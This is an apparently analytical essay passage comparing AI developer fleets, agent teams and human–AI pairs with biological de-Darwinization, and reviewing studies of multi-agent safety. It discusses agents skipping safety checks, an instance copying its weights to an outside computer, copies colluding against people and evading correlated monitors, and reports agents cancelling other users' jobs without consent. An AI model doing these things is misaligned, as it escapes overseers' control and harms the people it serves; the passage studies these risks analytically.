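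This is still some way from self-design, since Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants and people remained in control of the work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

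Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Employees' estimates were much higher. Some said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. Individual productivity also doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a whole company.

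As of late 2026, people and AI systems design successor systems together, and people still decide which designs to train and run. Harris's model would fit better if AI did more of the design while people kept control of the computing power. Faster research would also matter in Lo and Zhao's model if it shortened the training cycle. With 100 AI generations per human generation instead of 50, helpful lineages in the example without targeted help would fall to about 0.6% of their former relative size, rather than 8%.

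## Whether AI agents could become de-Darwinized parts of a larger whole

In the controls on AI reproduction discussed so far, people decide from outside which systems to fund, test and copy. A body instead de-Darwinizes its own cells, so that selection among them has little effect. Something similar might restrain AI agents if they became parts of a larger whole, such as a firm, a human society, a person paired with an AI system, or all the instances that one developer runs.

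### A developer's fleet compared with a body

Several features of AI deployment resemble the mechanisms of de-Darwinization. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey suggests that AI lineages that can copy themselves might need policing. The other comparisons in the table are inferred from biology, and nobody seems to have tested them.

| In organisms | In a developer's fleet | What it limits |
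|---|---|---|
| A body starts from one cell | All instances start from one approved set of weights | Variation among instances |
| Body cells can't found a new body | Instances can't alter the weights that later instances receive | What a successful instance passes on |
| A queen lays most of the eggs | The developer alone decides which weights to release | Competition among instances to reproduce |
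| A gene usually can't improve its odds of entering an egg or sperm | Software starts new instances without regard to how earlier ones behaved | The advantage of any trait an instance has |
| Worker bees eat one another's eggs | Monitors stop unauthorized copying | The gain from unauthorized copying |

A bottleneck helps most if the fleet passes through it often. Suppose 1% of a fleet's agents have stored a note that leads them to skip safety checks, and these agents leave 20% more copies in each round than the others. If copies keep the note, the share of agents with it reaches 2.5% after five rounds and 28% after 20. If the developer restarts every agent from the original files after five rounds, the share falls to zero.

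But a bottleneck also copies any flaw in the approved weights to every agent in the fleet. An animal embryo with a harmful mutation may die while other embryos survive. There are too few AI developers for selection to remove bad fleets in this way.

The separation between instances and weights is also incomplete. Rainey points out that retraining carries improvements from one version of an AI system into the next, much like Lamarckian inheritance. If developers train a new model on records of what earlier instances did, those instances can influence the new weights even though they never had access to the old ones, whereas a liver cell can't change an animal's eggs this way.

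A developer's monopoly on releasing models differs from a queen bee's monopoly on reproduction because worker bees are related to the queen's offspring and so benefit genetically when she reproduces. A developer can replace a model with an unrelated one, and the old model's instances gain nothing from that, so the developer's monopoly depends on enforcement. An instance that copied its weights to an outside computer would break the monopoly, somewhat as the cancers that spread among Tasmanian devils escaped the animals in which they began.

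The biggest difference between a fleet of AI agents and a body is that selection need not act on the fleet as a whole. Bodies have strong controls on cell division because animals with weaker controls left fewer offspring. A fleet has controls because its developer installed them, and the developer can remove them if they become expensive. A fleet's agents can be under good control even if the fleet doesn't reproduce, just as a mule's cells are under good control although mules almost never reproduce.

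A fleet of AI agents may be safer if it resembles a mule, which is sterile, rather than a horse. If fleets founded new fleets and competed, selection would favour whatever helped fleets spread, which might not be what people want. Cooperation among the agents doesn't make a fleet safe either. A tiger's cells cooperate as well as a sheep's do, and instances with the same weights might likewise work together smoothly on something harmful.

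### Firms and societies

Rainey argues that AI could give firms the ability to reproduce, which they ordinarily lack. A company's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge could become part of an AI system. Someone could then copy that system to a new place, where it would recruit new people and run a similar business. If some of these systems founded more businesses than others, competition could select among combinations of firm and AI. Rainey expects such businesses to hire and keep people who follow the AI system's routines.

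Franchise chains already copy manuals and training from one branch to the next. AI could make the copies more faithful, which would raise H (fidelity of inheritance) and bring firms closer to the paradigm case. But employees would then lose independence along with the AI agents. Unlike cells, employees could still resign, but resigning would protect them less if most employers used similar systems.

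Whole societies are less plausible candidates. One society may expand and replace another, which Rainey compares in the 2023 paper to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, but societies don't produce offspring societies as beehives produce new hives. A government could in principle assign people to closed groups, forbid them to have children with outsiders, and split any group that met some target. The new groups might still differ from their parent groups, and individuals would have reasons to break the rules, so someone would have to keep enforcing the rules from outside.

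The arrangement could sustain itself only if a single line of people in each group did all the reproducing, like queen bees. Continued selection among groups would then de-Darwinize everyone else. Rainey considers this extremely unlikely and says it would be horrific for people as they are now. Other researchers think human groups have already gone some way towards individuality. According to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Andersson and Czárán propose that closed human groups with their own cultures began to form higher-level units more than half a million years ago.

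### Devices that children inherit

Rainey thinks a transition that joins people to AI is much more likely. Suppose a law required everyone to have a personal AI device and required parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Each person-device pair would then have offspring that resembled it, and some pairs would have more offspring than others. The devices would not have to copy themselves or become part of anyone's body. The law would be a scaffold, like the reeds that allow bacterial mats to reproduce, and selection might later make the partners depend on each other even without the law. Parents already do something similar when they hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

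Rainey suggests that copying a device's contents from only one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria. For example, suppose a harmful program starts out on 1% of people's devices, and couples have 20% fewer children if either partner has it. If children inherit from both parents' devices and the program always displaces its alternative, it will be on about 78% of devices after ten generations. If children inherit only the contents of their mother's device, it will be on about 0.1%.

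Copying devices only from parent to child would de-Darwinize their contents, because a program could spread only through its owner's descendants. Its spread would then depend on how many children its owners had, which is different from their welfare. For example, a program that discouraged contraception could spread even if its owners regretted the results. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups would alter what parents pass on.

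Rainey's proposal also faces practical obstacles. Ten human generations take more than two centuries, and few parents would want their children to use 25-year-old software. Companies also send the same updates to millions of devices, which would erase many of the differences between families. The proposal shows that a human–AI pair could become a unit of selection, but it requires faithful inheritance, which present technology mostly works against.

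### Could people become like mitochondria?

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion article in *PNAS*, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg imagine an AI system that doesn't reproduce but is spread throughout society, where it advises people, learns from them and shapes what they do. They compare the combination of people and AI to a eukaryotic cell. AI would coordinate information, while people would provide energy and reproduction. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs of this, including AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

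These are signs of dependence, but dependence alone doesn't make people and AI systems one organism, just as relying on electricity hasn't made people one organism with their power stations. Selection also needs several human–AI wholes, and there would be only one if a single AI system served everyone. Bownds, who reposted the article's opening on a blog, suggests that different cultures might combine with different AI systems and compete. That would supply several wholes, but cultures would still have to produce offspring that resembled them.

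Rainey largely accepts this limit in a 2026 paper. A persistent AI system could change which people have the most children without combining with them to form a new evolutionary individual. The exception might be a society whose institutions allowed people to reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems, although the people would still be the ones reproducing.

The paper's main proposal concerns what Rainey calls an autogenic transition, in which something the lineage itself produced becomes part of what its members pass to their offspring. Inherited AI devices are the clearest case. AI lineages that copied themselves could reach a similar result in a different way, by becoming partners of people as free-living bacteria once became partners of other cells.

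Most things that lineages produce don't lead to new individuals. For example, a duplicated gene remains part of the organism, and a hammer part of its surroundings. An earlier draft by Rainey discusses language as a closer precedent for AI, because children reliably acquire it and society could not function without it. But AI might acquire evolutionary interests of its own, while language has none apart from those of its speakers.

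Hochberg described a human–AI transition as not "necessarily threatening", because in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms of life emerged. Such a transition could still be bad for the people who became parts, and Rainey warns that they could end up like mitochondria, which do essential work under the control of the nucleus. Creating AI would not protect people from this, because selection on the whole would not depend on which part came first. The warning is sound if such a whole ever reproduces and competes with others, but that step has the least evidence.

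A human–AI pair that met all these conditions might still not be a single mind. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a single mind would need further kinds of organization.

### Is AI already a major transition?

Müller and colleagues see parallels between recent AI development and the major transitions. AI systems are becoming more complex, new training methods change how they process information, and teams of agents make it harder to say what counts as one system. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks replies in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that such changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, and that they should "not yet" count as evidence of a transition comparable to the handful in the history of life.

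Brooks thinks AI could still bring about a major transition, either by producing a new realm of intelligent life or through a symbiosis in which people and machines evolve together. It seems right to treat this as a possibility, since complexity and teamwork can both increase without a new unit that reproduces. Calling a group of agents a team doesn't show that they function as one, as two studies from 2026 illustrate.

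### When every agent has the same weights

Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that AI agents trained to behave well individually can still behave badly as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) later investigated why, in teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

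A single agent usually chose more safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't reveal how a team of its copies will behave.

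Diffusion of responsibility was the main explanation in the sepsis task. Programmers kept to their own parts of the job, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients, or try to fix it. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

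Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. Together, these two changes raised the sepsis score 32 points above an ordinary team's.

The experiment is evidence about coordination, not selection, because no agent left copies or descendants. It does show that a bottleneck is not enough to make agents work as a single unit. These agents were as alike as the cells of a clone, yet they neglected the overall result. In a body, signals that evolved through selection among bodies regulate what each cell does, while AI teams have only the roles that people or other agents assign.

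The sepsis task also suggests that selection, if it acted on teams, might favor less safe ones. Programs that treated fewer patients cost less but missed more sepsis, so a hospital that kept the cheapest teams and copied their set-up would tend to spread this problem.

### When agents serve different people

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent had a different user, but the users had to share a resource. In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

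| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages | One agent each, without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams had more agents that never did anything. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents acted in teams of four but only 25% in teams of 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can do better overall while some of the people it serves do worse.

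Separate agents sometimes did better than a single coordinator. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for one agent that handled everyone. In another setting, agents often confirmed a shared order before reading a message about what someone else needed. When the software made them read their messages first, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change.

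These remedies improved the flow of information and made clear what each agent should do, which in biological terms increased integration. None involved de-Darwinization, since the agents had no reproduction to suppress. People could therefore make teams of agents safer without turning them into anything like an organism. However, Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents meet by chance, there may be nobody who can appoint a leader.

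### Coalitions of AI systems

Hendrycks had already argued that giving each AI agent a good goal would not guarantee a good result for the group. For example, in 2010 one US government agency ran a campaign to get people to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. The two studies of agent teams support this argument.

One of Hendrycks's remedies is an "AI Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a powerful state. AI systems, with help from people, would band together against any system that tried to seize power or exploit the others. Hendrycks bases the idea on Boehm's account of how human groups resist would-be tyrants. Weapons make this resistance easier because they let weaker people defeat a stronger one.

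The proposal resembles policing among honeybees, but relatedness favours policing in bees, and AI systems would need a comparable reason to protect people. Hendrycks suggests designing them so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well, but admits that they might eventually evolve a way around this. Corals and the algae inside them stay together despite being unequal partners, but each supplies something the other needs, and Hendrycks doubts that people will have much to offer advanced AI.

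A coalition also fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, or if its members collude against people. Hendrycks acknowledges both dangers. Collusion is especially worrying if the members are copies of one model, because they may all respond the same way to the same opportunity.

Copies are also poor monitors of one another. Suppose ten monitors each miss half of all attempts to seize power. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only about one attempt in 1,000. If they all miss the same attempts, ten monitors are no better than one. A bottleneck works by removing variety, which makes policing less effective. A developer could use both methods by keeping its own fleet uniform and monitoring it with different models.

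### Competition between the wholes

Even if a developer perfectly controlled its fleet of AI agents, it would still compete with other developers, just as bodies kept competing after their cells stopped competing with one another. Hendrycks makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop but attack others. A firm whose AI agents worked together perfectly might be a stronger rival, and its competitors would then have more reason to cut corners on safety.

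Hendrycks's proposals for regulation address this problem more directly. Governments would approve AI systems before release, as US regulators approve aircraft designs, and would sign treaties limiting dangerous uses. He cites agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rival states can accept such limits. Those agreements have reduced the dangers but not eliminated them.

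Under regulation, firms could still compete on price or quality, but they could no longer gain by releasing systems that failed the safety rules. Such rules could bind every developer in a country, unlike the controls inside a single fleet. Between countries, the rules would depend on rival governments, and no higher authority controls governments the way a body controls its cells.
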